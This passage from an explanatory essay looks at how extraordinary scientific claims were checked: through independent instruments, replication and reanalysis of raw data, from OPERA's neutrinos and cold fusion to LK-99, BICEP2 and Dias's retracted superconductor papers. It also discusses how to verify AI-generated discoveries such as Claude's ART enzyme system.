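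The agreement between the two runs was also partly luck. OPERA had two timing faults with opposite effects, and the second grew and shrank in a regular cycle. Strassler estimates that if the neutrinos of the original run had been spread evenly over that cycle, they would have seemed perhaps half as early as those of the rerun. The team would then have known in November that something was wrong.

### A fibre and a clock

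In early December 2011 the team remeasured how long the time signal took to get from the surface to the output of the master clock. It took about 41,075 nanoseconds, up from about 41,000 when last measured in 2007. Within days somebody found that the fibre was not fully screwed into the box that turned its light pulses into electrical signals. When they tightened it, the delay returned to its old value.

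A partly connected fibre carries less light. Each light pulse built up a voltage in the box, and the master clock responded once the voltage reached a set level. With less light, the voltage rose more slowly, so the clock received its time signal late and ran 73 nanoseconds behind. A neutrino that arrived at exactly noon would get a time stamp slightly before noon.

The second fault was in the master clock, which gained 74 nanoseconds over each 0.6-second cycle before a new signal reset it. This made neutrinos seem late, by an amount that grew from zero at the start of a cycle to 74 nanoseconds at the end. CERN's neutrinos tended to arrive near the start, so the second fault cancelled only part of the first.

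That explained the state of the equipment in December 2011, but the team also had to know whether the fibre had been loose when it collected its data. A photograph taken in October for another purpose showed the bad connection, which discredited the rerun, but there were no earlier photographs. The answer came from LVD, another detector in the same laboratory, about 160 metres from OPERA. Nearly all the muons from cosmic rays that reach an underground laboratory come from above. In one direction, however, the mountain is thin enough to let some through almost horizontally, and nearly 100 a year crossed both detectors.

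A muon takes the same time to cover the 160 metres between the LVD and OPERA detectors in any year, so a change in the measured time must come from one of the clocks. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, compared 306 such muons recorded from 2007 to 2012. OPERA's times shifted by 73 ± 9 nanoseconds in August 2008 and shifted back in December 2011. LVD's clocks had agreed with one another throughout, so the fault was in OPERA's timing. The fibre had therefore been loose during all of the neutrino measurements of 2009 to 2011.

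LVD could time a single muon only to about 50 nanoseconds, far worse than the precision OPERA needed for its neutrinos. But its timing errors were independent of OPERA's, and averaging over many muons made up for the imprecision. The comparison did not depend on CERN's beam or the distance to Geneva. Most of those muons had passed through both detectors before the September announcement, so the comparison could have exposed the fault in time. Strassler could not find out why nobody had made the comparison earlier.

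Correcting both faults reduced OPERA's main result from 57.8 nanoseconds (the figure in a revised analysis of November 2011) to 6.5, with a statistical error of 7.4 and a systematic error of about 8. The rerun's result changed from about 62 nanoseconds to −1.9. Both corrected results are consistent with neutrinos travelling at the speed of light. By then, the collaboration had voted on motions of no confidence in Ereditato and in Dario Autiero, who had presented the result. Scientific American's *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down* reports that the motions won a majority but fell short of the two-thirds needed to remove the two leaders, who resigned anyway.

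### ICARUS

ICARUS, a tank of liquid argon elsewhere in the Gran Sasso laboratory, received the same beam and detected seven neutrinos during the rerun. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, March 2012) reported that these neutrinos arrived on average 0.3 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a statistical error of 4.9 nanoseconds and a systematic error of 9.0. Seven neutrinos were enough to test OPERA's original result because the supposed effect was so large. The two results differed by about four times their combined uncertainty.

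ICARUS timed neutrinos independently of OPERA only in the last, underground stretch of the timing system, although CERN described its timing as independent. ICARUS had its own detector, electronics and delay measurements for the fibre down from the surface, but it relied on the same beam monitor at CERN, the same GPS link between the two sites and much the same survey of the distance. If the two experiments had agreed, that would have been weaker evidence than it looked, because a fault in the GPS link would have affected both results. But they disagreed, and the shared equipment could not explain the difference. The cause had to be something that only one of them used, which pointed to the underground part of OPERA's timing.

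OPERA had already reported its two suspected faults in February, so ICARUS confirmed the mistake rather than discovering it. For the final test, CERN sent short bursts of neutrinos again for two weeks in May 2012, and the laboratories added new timing systems alongside the old one. *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Baiboussinov and colleagues, 2012) describes extra GPS receivers at both ends and a system called White Rabbit, which continuously measures and corrects for the delay along a fibre. Another Gran Sasso experiment, Borexino, contributed a third system. ICARUS caught 25 neutrinos, which arrived on average 0.10 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a statistical error of 0.67 and a systematic error of 2.39. In June CERN's research director announced that Borexino, ICARUS, LVD and OPERA all found neutrinos travelling at the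 speed of light.

The checks differed in how much of the original equipment they replaced:

| Check | Link between CERN and Gran Sasso | Timing underground | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPERA rerun, autumn 2011 | OPERA's | OPERA's | OPERA | about 62 ns early |
| ICARUS, autumn 2011 | OPERA's | ICARUS's | ICARUS | 0.3 ns early |
| Muons, 2007 to 2012 | not needed | LVD's against OPERA's | LVD and OPERA | 73 ns shift at OPERA |
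| ICARUS, May 2012 | OPERA's and new ones | several systems | ICARUS | 0.1 ns early |

### Evidence that needed no new clock

Physicists had good reasons to reject the claim long before anyone found the fibre. One came from a supernova whose light and neutrinos reached Earth in 1987 after travelling for about 168,000 years. If its neutrinos had been faster than light by the same fraction as OPERA's, about 25 parts in a million, they would have arrived about four years before the light, but they arrived within hours of it. Observations of this supernova limit any excess speed to 2 parts in a billion, less than a ten-thousandth of OPERA's figure.

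The supernova's neutrinos had over a thousand times less energy than CERN's, however, so a defender of the claim could suppose that only energetic neutrinos break the limit. Cohen and Glashow (2011), in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities*, closed off that escape in a paper dated a week after the announcement. A charged particle that moves through water faster than light does in water gives off light, known as Cherenkov radiation, and loses energy. Cohen and Glashow showed that a neutrino moving faster than light in empty space would lose energy in a similar way, mainly by creating pairs of electrons and positrons. They calculated how much energy it would lose per unit of distance:

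dE/dx = −k × (G² / 192π³) × E⁶ × δ³

Here E is the neutrino's energy, G is the strength of the weak nuclear force, and k is a constant equal to 25/448. The excess speed enters through δ, which is calculated by squaring the neutrino's speed, measured as a multiple of the speed of light, and subtracting 1. For OPERA's neutrinos, δ was about 0.00005. Because the energy is raised to the sixth power, a neutrino with twice the energy loses energy 64 times as fast. Each pair would carry off about three-quarters of the neutrino's energy, so a high-energy neutrino would keep losing energy quickly until most of it was gone. Over 730 km, almost any neutrino that started well above 12.5 GeV (billion electronvolts) would end up close to that value.

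OPERA's own paper contradicted this prediction. The team had measured the energies of about 5,500 neutrinos to see whether the effect depended on energy. The average was 28 GeV, and the more energetic half averaged 43 GeV. If the neutrinos had been as fast as OPERA's timing implied, hardly any with such energies should have reached Italy. ICARUS then searched its data for the electron-positron pairs and found none.

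The argument assumes that energy and momentum are conserved in the usual way, which a theorist might give up along with the speed limit. It also does not show where the mistake was. But it took two theorists one week and needed no new data, while the independent measurements took months. The fastest way to test an extraordinary claim is often to work out what else would have to be true and see whether existing observations rule it out.

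An older timing experiment, MINOS, was much less help. In 2007 it had reported that neutrinos sent 735 km through the United States exceeded the speed of light by 51 parts in a million, with an uncertainty of 29. This result was compatible with both OPERA's claim and the speed of light. An independent measurement can settle a dispute only if it is precise enough to tell the two answers apart.

### The W boson and a closed accelerator

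OPERA's members could tighten the fibre, but the physicists behind another extraordinary result no longer had a running experiment to check. Their experiment, CDF, had recorded collisions at the Tevatron, a Fermilab accelerator that shut down permanently a week after the OPERA announcement. CDF's members spent a decade analysing the data. In April 2022 they published a mass for the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force, that was nearly seven sigma away from the prediction of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles.

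A W boson decays almost instantly, so the physicists looked for decays into a neutrino, which escapes unseen, and an electron or muon, whose momentum they could measure. They inferred the boson's mass from the spread of those momenta. An error of 0.1% in the momentum scale would account for the whole disagreement with theory. CDF had calibrated the scale much more precisely than that, using particles of known mass, and had hidden the result from its own analysts until the analysis was complete.

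Nobody can collect more data with CDF, but other detectors can measure the same mass. D0, the Tevatron's other large detector, had already done so in 2012. ATLAS and CMS have since measured it at the Large Hadron Collider, which collides protons with protons, whereas the Tevatron collided them with antiprotons. CMS announced its value in September 2024 after analysing more than 100 million W decays. The table gives masses in MeV, the unit physicists use for particle masses.

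| | Mass of the W boson | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Model prediction | 80,357 | 6 |
| D0 (2012) | 80,375 | 23 |
| CDF (2022) | 80,433.5 | 9.4 |
| ATLAS (2024) | 80,366.5 | 15.9 |
| CMS (2024) | 80,360.2 | 9.9 |

CMS's measurement is almost as precise as CDF's, and the two differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty, so at least one is wrong by much more than its stated uncertainty. The ATLAS and D0 measurements and the theoretical prediction are all closer to CMS's result. The most likely explanation is a systematic error in CDF's measurement, though the experiments are not entirely independent. For example, all of them need a model of how quarks share the momentum inside a proton. In 2023 a working group with members from several of the experiments adjusted the earlier measurements to use the same theoretical assumptions. It found that CDF's result still disagreed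 with the others, which agreed well among themselves.

The evidence against a heavy W boson is strong, but nobody has found a fault that explains the CDF result as the loose fibre explained OPERA's. The OPERA team found a fault of the right size, showed when it began and ended, and saw the anomaly vanish once they corrected for it. CDF's members can still search their stored data and software for an error, but if the detector caused it, they may never be able to prove it. In the meantime, physicists can reasonably use the other measurements.

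### What counts as a separate instrument for an AI claim

Running an AI model again on the same question resembles OPERA's rerun. A second run with different random choices can show whether the first answer was a fluke of those choices, much as the short pulses tested the statistical method. But both runs share the same training, and usually the same tools and data. Suppose an AI system announces, based on a computer simulation, that a new compound will conduct electricity without resistance at room temperature. If the simulation mishandles that kind of compound, the system could get the same wrong answer every time it runs the simulation. A different AI model that used the same simulation would repeat the error, even if the two models had no errors in common.

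Scientists can judge a proposed check by listing everything the original result depended on and crossing out whatever the check replaces. For the imaginary compound, a second simulation that other people wrote with a different method would replace the program, but it would still share the known physics and perhaps the assumed crystal structure. Making the compound in a laboratory and measuring its resistance would replace nearly everything, because the measurement would not depend on the AI system or the simulation. The laboratory could still share the original recipe, and the chemists might not make the compound the AI system described, so they would also have to confirm its structure.

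Sometimes the instrument needed for a separate check already exists. Yaghi's students could test an AI system's suggestions in two weeks because they had a working chemistry laboratory. The OPERA dispute ended within nine months because the equipment to check the result already existed too. LVD had been taking data since 1992, and ICARUS used a kind of detector that the physicist Carlo Rubbia had proposed in 1977. CERN also had a beam it could adapt. Designing, funding, building and calibrating a second detector after the announcement would have taken years.

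A fast AI system could shorten parts of this work. Much of the evidence against the claim was already available in September 2011, and an AI system might have derived the Cohen-Glashow argument in an afternoon, or noticed that nobody had remeasured the fibre's delay since 2007 and that LVD's muon records offered a check. But it could not have made muons cross the mountain more often than about 100 times a year, or produced more neutrinos from the same beam. Experiments also have to wait for accelerator time, detector calibration and, in some cases, samples that take weeks to grow.

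Such delays matter more as claims become quicker to produce. Testing one anomaly at Gran Sasso took four experiments and two special runs of CERN's beam. An AI system could propose hundreds of equally surprising effects in a day, and laboratories would have to choose which few to test. The most practical preparation is to keep separate instruments running before anyone needs them, as CERN does with ATLAS and CMS. Until such an instrument exists, a surprising AI result is best called an anomaly, as OPERA's physicists called theirs.

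## Replication in other laboratories

Building a separate instrument can take years, so scientists usually respond to a surprising experiment by trying to repeat it in another laboratory. Replication requires complete instructions, the skill to follow them, the right materials, and time. The people involved also have to agree on what would count as success, and many of the longest disputes start with disagreement over this.

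Written instructions tend to be incomplete because the people who write them do not know which details matter. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. None succeeded from published papers alone, and all those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Even with that contact, a builder could fail because a wire was a few inches too long. Nobody disputed whether a finished laser worked, since a good one could vaporise concrete.

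### Cold fusion

At a University of Utah press conference on 23 March 1989, the electrochemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion on a laboratory bench. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as in the Sun, and normally needs temperatures of millions of degrees. Pons and Fleischmann had passed an electric current between platinum and palladium in heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen, and palladium absorbs large amounts of deuterium. They said the cell gave off more heat than the current or any chemical reaction could supply, and concluded that the deuterium inside the palladium must be fusing.

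Their paper did not appear until April, and laboratories around the world started without it. Some chemists worked from faxed drafts, newspaper photographs and television footage. The paper left out much of what replicators needed to know about preparing the palladium. It also gave no results from a cell of ordinary water, which should have stayed cooler if fusion was producing the heat.

The first reports seemed to confirm the claim. On 10 April a team at Texas A&M University announced excess heat, and another at Georgia Tech announced neutrons, which fusion should produce. Georgia Tech withdrew its result within days because its neutron detector responded to heat. The Texas team later traced at least part of its excess to a badly grounded temperature sensor. Laboratories that saw nothing had less reason to call reporters, so news coverage in the first few weeks made the claim look stronger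 than it was.

Measuring the heat was hard because a chemist has to know how much electrical energy goes in, how much leaves with the gas that bubbles off, and the true temperature of the liquid. At a physics meeting in Baltimore on 1 May, Nathan Lewis of the California Institute of Technology reported that his group had found no excess heat. He also showed that an unstirred cell can have warm spots, so a thermometer in the wrong place gives a false excess. Fleischmann and Pons replied that the bubbles stirred their cells well enough.

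Measuring radiation was a clearer test. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they release a neutron about half the time, so one watt of fusion should produce nearly a trillion neutrons a second. Anyone standing a metre away would receive a fatal dose of radiation within about an hour. Fleischmann and Pons claimed watts of power but reported only about 40,000 neutrons a second, roughly a 20-millionth of what a single watt should produce. They also reported gamma rays, which appear when water absorbs neutrons, but physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) showed that the published signal had the wrong shape. In May and June, a team led by the physicist Michael Salamon kept radiation detectors beside the cells in Pons's own laboratory for five weeks and saw no sign of fusion.

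A US Department of Energy panel of scientists visited several laboratories and reported in November 1989 that the evidence for a new nuclear process was unpersuasive. The panel advised against a special research programme but supported modest funding for careful experiments on the open questions.

Supporters of cold fusion said that the laboratories that failed to replicate it had used the wrong palladium, packed too little deuterium into it, or given up too soon. These objections had some basis, because batches of palladium vary and a thick rod takes a long time to fill. But nobody could predict which rods would work. The only reliable sign of a good rod was that it produced excess heat, so no failure could count against the claim. In 2019, a research team that Google had funded for four years reported that it had found no evidence of cold fusion.

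### The experimenters' regress

Collins described this kind of circle in *Changing Order* (1985), four years before cold fusion. His main example was Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves. Weber's detectors were aluminium cylinders weighing more than a tonne that should ring very faintly when a wave passed. He kept one near Washington and another near Chicago and counted how often both rang at once. By the mid-1970s several other groups had built similar detectors and found nothing, but Weber could always answer that their detectors differed from his.

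Collins called the difficulty the experimenters' regress. Physicists need a good detector to find out whether detectable gravitational waves reach the Earth. They can tell whether a detector is good only by seeing whether it gives the right result, but the right result depends on whether there are waves to detect. Collins concluded that experiments alone could not have ended the argument, and that physicists also relied on their opinions of one another's competence and on who argued most forcefully.

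The philosopher and former physicist Allan Franklin disagreed in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994). Weber's critics had calibrated their detectors by giving the bars small electrical pulses of known energy, and the detectors registered them. Weber analysed his data differently and thought his method was better at finding real waves, so some critics also ran his method on their own data and still found nothing.

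Critics also found mistakes in Weber's work. A programming error had created nearly all the matches on one of his data tapes. He had also reported matches between his own detector and that of a rival, David Douglass, but he had confused two time zones, so the recordings he compared were about four hours apart. No gravitational wave could have caused those matches, so his method must have been finding patterns in noise.

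Collins replied that an electrical pulse is only a stand-in for a gravitational wave, and that calibration assumes the two affect a bar in the same way. He has a point, but the assumption was modest for Weber's bars, since Einstein's theory specifies how a wave should move the metal. Critics could also identify the time-zone mistake without that assumption. Franklin's argument about Weber is stronger, and LIGO's 2015 detection later supported the critics, because the wave would have been far too weak for Weber's bars to register.

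The regress is a more serious problem when nobody can make a stand-in. In a cold-fusion experiment, researchers can test the heat measurement with an electric heater and the neutron detector with a radioactive source. But no calibration could show whether the palladium was in the state that supporters said was necessary.

### LK-99

The quickest of the famous replication efforts began on 22 July 2023, when a South Korean group posted two papers claiming that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure. Superconductors carry electricity with no resistance, but every known one needs extreme cold or enormous pressure. The group's main evidence was a sharp drop in resistance as the material cooled past about 105 °C and a video of a flake partly floating above a magnet, as superconductors can.

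The published recipe was cheap to follow. A chemist grinds together compounds of lead, copper, sulphur and phosphorus and bakes them in a sealed tube at 925 °C. The slowest ingredient takes 48 hours to make and the final baking takes 5 to 20 hours, so a laboratory with an ordinary furnace could have a sample within a week. By the end of July, teams in India and China had reported that their samples did not superconduct. In early August a group in Wuhan posted a video of a floating speck, and one in Nanjing reported zero resistance at −163 °C, a result that other teams did not see.

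Researchers then explained both pieces of evidence. A group at Peking University found that its samples were weakly magnetic in the ordinary way, which was enough to prop up one end of a flake. Derrick van Gennep, a former Harvard researcher, made a similar video with compressed graphite and iron filings.

The drop in resistance came from an impurity, copper sulphide, which forms from the large amount of spare copper and sulphur that the recipe leaves. Prashant Jain, a chemist in Illinois, recognised the temperature in the Korean paper, because copper sulphide changes its crystal structure at about 104 °C and its resistance drops sharply when it does. Researchers at the Institute of Physics in Beijing made one sample with about 5% copper sulphide and another with about 70%. Only the second showed a sudden drop much like the one in the Korean paper. In mid-August, researchers at a Max Planck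 institute in Stuttgart grew pure crystals of the material by a different method, without sulphur. The crystals were purple and transparent, and hardly conducted electricity. *Nature* reported on 16 August, 25 days after the first papers, that the mystery was solved.

Cheap ingredients and a public recipe were the main reasons for the speed, but the test was also unusually clear, because physicists agree on what a superconductor does and can measure it in an afternoon. The dispute ended because the sceptics explained why the original samples had behaved as they did. If they had only reported failures, the Korean group could have said that the recipe was delicate, and the dispute could have continued.

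The LK-99 case also shows that replication can repeat an error. Teams that followed the recipe could make the same impurity and measure the same drop in resistance. Their agreement showed that the drop was real, but not that LK-99 was a superconductor. The Beijing and Stuttgart groups found the cause of the drop by changing the recipe.

Particle physicists have had a similar problem for decades. In the 1990s, an experiment at Los Alamos called LSND detected more neutrinos of one type than expected, a possible sign of a new kind of neutrino. Later, an experiment at Fermilab called MiniBooNE found a similar excess, while others, including MINOS, did not. Symmetry quotes the physicist Jenny Thomas, who accepts that both experiments measured an excess but asks whether the extra events are a real signal or a background that the teams estimated badly. A second excess makes a fluke unlikely, but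 both teams could have made the same error in estimating the background.

### An enzyme system found by Claude

AI systems now make claims about the physical world too. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic says in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its scientists gave only high-level direction. The title's comparison to CRISPR is a big one because CRISPR, a bacterial defence system with a distinctive pattern of repeated DNA, became the basis of modern gene editing.

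The technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, makes a narrower claim. It describes a family of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in unusually large phages. Next to the enzyme's gene, the researchers found a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long. They call the system array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART.

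*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. After a single brief, the search ran for 21.5 hours over 949 agent sessions without human input. One agent carried out each task while another reviewed it. The agents sifted about 200,000 groups of enzymes and filed 19 reports for people to read. An agent found ART on a side path, when it was reading raw DNA beside an odd enzyme and noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before writing up the find, the agent worked out how many repeats there were, checked whether any known system looked similar and searched for earlier papers on it.

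People at Anthropic then did all the laboratory work, which showed that the repeated DNA produces a set of distinct short RNAs. Constantin reports that in data other scientists had already published on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the short RNAs accounted for up to 8% of all the phage's RNA 15 minutes into an infection. That suggests the repeats have a function. But Anthropic's team has not shown that the enzyme is active or acts on these RNAs, and nobody has established what the system does for the phage.

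Some parts of this would take outsiders much longer to check than others. Anyone with the DNA sequences can look for the repeats on a computer, which should take hours. Repeating the RNA tests needs a laboratory and probably several weeks. Working out the function could take years, and until somebody does, nobody will know whether the resemblance to CRISPR means the two work alike. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT, reviewed the report and called the finding "genuinely intriguing", but no outside laboratory appears to have published a repeat of the bench work in the ten weeks after the announcement.

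The argument since September has been mostly about credit. In Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team first came across the enzymes in 2022 and had known of the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published, but its members had shared unpublished information with Claude, and Mestre asks whether Anthropic trained later models on it. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them. Nobody has published evidence that settles the question.

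Mestre's complaint is also some of the best outside support for the basic finding. If his account is right, two groups noticed the same enzymes and repeats, which makes it less likely that Claude misread the DNA, though neither observation shows what the enzyme does. But if information from Copenhagen reached the model, the second observation partly depends on the first. Even without a leak, both groups may have relied on some of the same public sequences, and an error in those would mislead both.

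Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article, describes a widely shared post in which one of them argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that real discoveries come from working out what the system does. By that standard, Anthropic has a promising lead but not yet a discovery. The technical report is more careful than the publicity on this point, because it states plainly what the team has not shown.

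### The phage result that Google's system matched

In an earlier case, researchers did the laboratory work before they asked the AI system. In February 2025 Google introduced its AI co-scientist, a set of agents that use its Gemini model to propose and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London tried it on a question they had already answered but not published. They study small pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria inside a protein shell. The shell needs a tail to get into a cell, and each kind of tail fits only certain bacteria. The question was how the same piece of DNA turned up in many different species.

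The Imperial team had found that these pieces of DNA make their own shells but take tails from several different phages, so they can enter whatever bacteria those phages infect. After two days, the co-scientist ranked the same explanation highest. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it did not.

The objection is that part of the answer had already been published. In 2023 the same laboratory published a paper reporting that these pieces of DNA take tails from phages, and the co-scientist had access to it. The system still had to work out that the tails could come from phages of different species. Penadés has acknowledged that the separate parts of the answer had already appeared, and he credits the system with putting them together. The people who wrote the question also knew the answer, and their wording may have pointed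 towards it.

News reports misleadingly compared the system's two days with a decade of human work. Much of the human time went on experiments that showed the idea was true. The co-scientist ran no experiments and produced no new data, so its agreement adds little evidence about the bacteria. The exercise tested the AI system on a question whose answer was partly hidden, and the system did well. A stricter test would use a result with no close published precedent and a question written by somebody who did not know the answer.

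### How long replication takes, and what robots can shorten

| Claim | Time from announcement to a clear outside verdict | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| LK-99 (2023) | 25 days | Baking samples and identifying the impurity |
| Cold fusion (1989) | 6 weeks to the Baltimore meeting, 8 months to the panel's report | Filling palladium and measuring small amounts of heat |
| Weber's waves (1969) | 5 to 6 years | Building and running new detectors |
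| ART (2026) | None after 10 weeks | Its function is unknown |

Laboratory robots can weigh, mix and pipette without a break, run many samples side by side and record every step. The A-Lab in Berkeley makes inorganic powders this way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude may one day run laboratory equipment itself, "but we aren't doing that today".

Robots help most when every test follows the same steps. In another Anthropic project, Claude designed proteins meant to stick to particular targets, and two outside firms made and tested them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports successes against 14 of 15 targets. One of the firms, Adaptyv, takes designs from people or AI agents through a website and says its automated stations run the experiments many times faster and cheaper than scientists working by hand. Adaptyv sells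 this service, so it has a reason to exaggerate the speed. The work suits machines, though, because only the protein changes from one test to the next and everyone agrees on what counts as success. These were first tests of new designs, so another laboratory would still have to repeat them to replicate the results. Anthropic and Adaptyv made that easier by releasing the protein sequences and the data.

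A robot's program is also a better recipe than a paper's methods section, because it has to specify every movement. Another laboratory with the same machines could run it without the visits that Collins's laser builders needed. But two laboratories with the same program, machines and suppliers would share many of their errors, and would probably make the same impurity.

Much of the time a replication takes is spent on processes that robots can't speed up. Making LK-99 takes at least 53 hours of heating, for example, and bacteria need time to grow. Suppose a replication takes 20 days, with 5 spent handling samples and 15 spent heating, growing and waiting. Robots that handle samples ten times as fast would reduce the total only to 15.5 days. They could run a hundred such experiments at once, which would help with the backlog that fast AI systems are likely to create, but the first result would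 still take 15.5 days.

Laboratory robots could not have sped up the decisive step with LK-99, when Jain connected a temperature in a new paper with a known property of copper sulphide. AI systems that search the literature may be very good at making such connections, and could have suggested the impurity on the day the papers appeared. Someone would still have had to test the suggestion by making samples with different amounts of copper sulphide.

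Faster tests are not necessarily more conclusive, either. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a biomedical test is often only partly informative. If a laboratory looks for activity in ART's enzyme and finds none, the enzyme may be inactive, or the biologists may have chosen the wrong bacteria, RNA or temperature. To narrow this down, they can run the same test on a related enzyme that is known to work, much as Weber's critics fed known pulses into their bars. They could also agree beforehand which results would count against the comparison with CRISPR. The cold-fusion researchers never managed to reach that kind of agreement for palladium.

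## Reanalysis of the raw data

A critic with the original data doesn't need the right samples or months of laboratory time. The claimants also cannot object that the critic used different materials or apparatus, because the measurements are their own. Defenders of cold fusion could always make that objection to a failed replication by saying it had used the wrong palladium.

Reanalysis can settle a claim because a published graph depends on many steps taken after the measurement. An analyst subtracts a background, chooses a range, leaves out readings that look faulty and decides which explanations to consider. A mistake in any of these steps leaves the raw data intact, so anyone who has the data can redo the step. Faults in the equipment, such as OPERA's loose fibre, are much harder to find this way.

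### BICEP2 and the dust

On 17 March 2014 the team behind BICEP2, a small telescope at the South Pole, announced traces of gravitational waves from the first instants of the universe. Many cosmologists think that the universe expanded enormously within a tiny fraction of its first second, in an event called inflation. Inflation should have produced gravitational waves, which should have left faint swirls in the polarization (the direction in which light vibrates) of the oldest light in the sky. The number r compares the strength of these waves with that of the density ripples that later grew into galaxies. In *Detection of B-Mode Polarization at Degree Angular Scales by BICEP2*, Ade, Aikin and colleagues (2014) estimated r at 0.20 and disfavoured a value of zero at 7.0 sigma.

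Dust in our own galaxy also gives off polarized light and can make the same swirls, but the 7.0 sigma figure did not account for it. Dust and ancient light differ in how their brightness changes with frequency, but BICEP2 observed at only one frequency, 150 GHz. A comparison with an older telescope's map at 100 GHz favoured ancient light by only 1.7 sigma, which chance would produce about one time in 22. Available dust models predicted a signal five to ten times too weak to explain the swirls, but few measurements supported those models. The BICEP2 team conceded in the published paper that dust might account for the whole signal.

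Outsiders started reanalysing the results within weeks. In May, *A joint analysis of Planck and BICEP2 B modes* (2014), by Mortonson and Seljak, combined BICEP2's results with data from the European satellite Planck and let the amount of dust vary. The combined data favoured no gravitational waves, with r below 0.11. *Constraint on the primordial gravitational waves* (2014) describes another analysis from about the same time, in which Flauger, Hill and Spergel made four separate estimates of the dust in BICEP2's patch of sky. They concluded that BICEP2's data alone could not distinguish dust from gravitational waves. In September the Planck team released dust measurements that implied a dust signal about as large as BICEP2's entire signal.

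The two teams then pooled their data. Planck had mapped the whole sky at seven frequencies, up to 353 GHz, where dust is far brighter than at 150 GHz. Its map of BICEP2's patch was about 20 times noisier at a comparable frequency, so neither team could have settled the question alone. If dust had made the swirls at 150 GHz, the same swirls should appear at 353 GHz, and many of them did. *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data* (Ade, Aghanim and colleagues, 2015) found strong evidence for dust and no significant evidence for gravitational waves from inflation. The data showed only that r was below 0.12, with 95% confidence.

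Repeating the observation would have made the claim look stronger. The Keck Array, a group of similar telescopes at the same site, observed the same patch of sky at the same frequency and detected the same excess. The telescopes had measured the excess correctly, but the researchers had misidentified its cause.

### Ranga Dias's superconductors

The BICEP2 dispute took less than a year because both teams were willing to share their data. Critics of Ranga Dias, a physicist at the University of Rochester, had to wait longer. In October 2020 his team reported in *Nature* that a compound of carbon, sulphur and hydrogen became a superconductor at about 15 °C and 2.6 million times atmospheric pressure. Few laboratories can squeeze a sample that hard between two diamonds, so replication would be slow.

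Superconductors push out magnetic fields, so a sample's magnetic response should drop sharply when it becomes superconducting. In a diamond press, the sample is tiny and the equipment produces a large background signal, which researchers subtract. The published curves showed a clean drop after this subtraction. *Absence of magnetic evidence for superconductivity in hydrides under high pressure* (2021), by the physicists Jorge Hirsch and Frank Marsiglio, examined a small inset that plotted the signal before subtraction. In a similar experiment on ytterbium, the background was a smooth line with a small drop on it. In Dias's data, the signal rose steeply at lower temperatures, which suggested a fault in the measurement or some other magnetic change. Data in an older paper on europium, which shared an author with Dias's paper, had the same odd shape. Its authors retracted that paper in 2021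 after comparing its figures with the original data.

Hirsch began asking for the data behind the curves soon after publication. Dias and his colleague Ashkan Salamat released the numbers more than 13 months after the *Nature* paper, in tables in *Standard Superconductivity in Carbonaceous Sulfur Hydride* (2021). Hirsch and Dirk van der Marel, of the University of Geneva, found that one of the published curves could be separated into a smooth line and a staircase of equal steps. They argued that an ordinary measurement followed by a background subtraction would not produce that pattern. Critics suspected that somebody had derived the "raw" numbers from the finished curve. In September 2022 *Nature* retracted the paper over the authors' objections, saying that they had subtracted the background by a non-standard method that the paper did not describe.

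In March 2023 Dias's team announced another room-temperature superconductor, one that worked at far lower pressure. *Nature* retracted the paper within eight months at the request of eight of its eleven authors. Meanwhile, James Hamlin, a physicist at the University of Florida, had noticed that a curve in a third Dias paper closely matched one for a different material in Dias's doctoral thesis, and the journal retracted that paper too. Three earlier university inquiries had not led to a full investigation, but in early 2024 outside investigators working for the university, who could examine the laboratory's files, concluded that Dias had fabricated and falsified data. Dias denied wrongdoing.

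### A missing part of a graph

Reanalysis of raw data can also overturn a claim when no data were fabricated. In March 2018 a group at Delft University of Technology, working with Microsoft, reported strong evidence for Majorana zero modes, unusual states that theorists expect at the ends of certain superconducting wires. Microsoft hopes to build a quantum computer from them. Theory predicts that the wire's conductance, a measure of how easily current flows, will rise to one exact value and stay there. The paper's graphs showed such a plateau.

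Two physicists who had once worked in the same group, Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik, obtained fuller data in late 2019, more than a year and a half after publication. The authors had left out parts of the measured range and had unnecessarily corrected one graph for electrical jumps. When the authors replotted the full range, some readings fell clearly outside the plateau. They retracted the paper in March 2021. A panel of outside experts found no fabrication and thought the authors had most likely overlooked the data that did not fit because they were excited. The published readings were real, so scrutinizing the paper alone would not have exposed the problem.

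### Microsoft's pass-or-fail test

An automated test ought to prevent this kind of selection. In 2021 Microsoft's physicists proposed the topological gap protocol, in which software takes electrical measurements of a wire and reports whether it contains the topological phase that produces Majorana modes. In 2023 they announced that several devices had passed, and estimated that a passing device had a less than 8% chance of lacking the phase.

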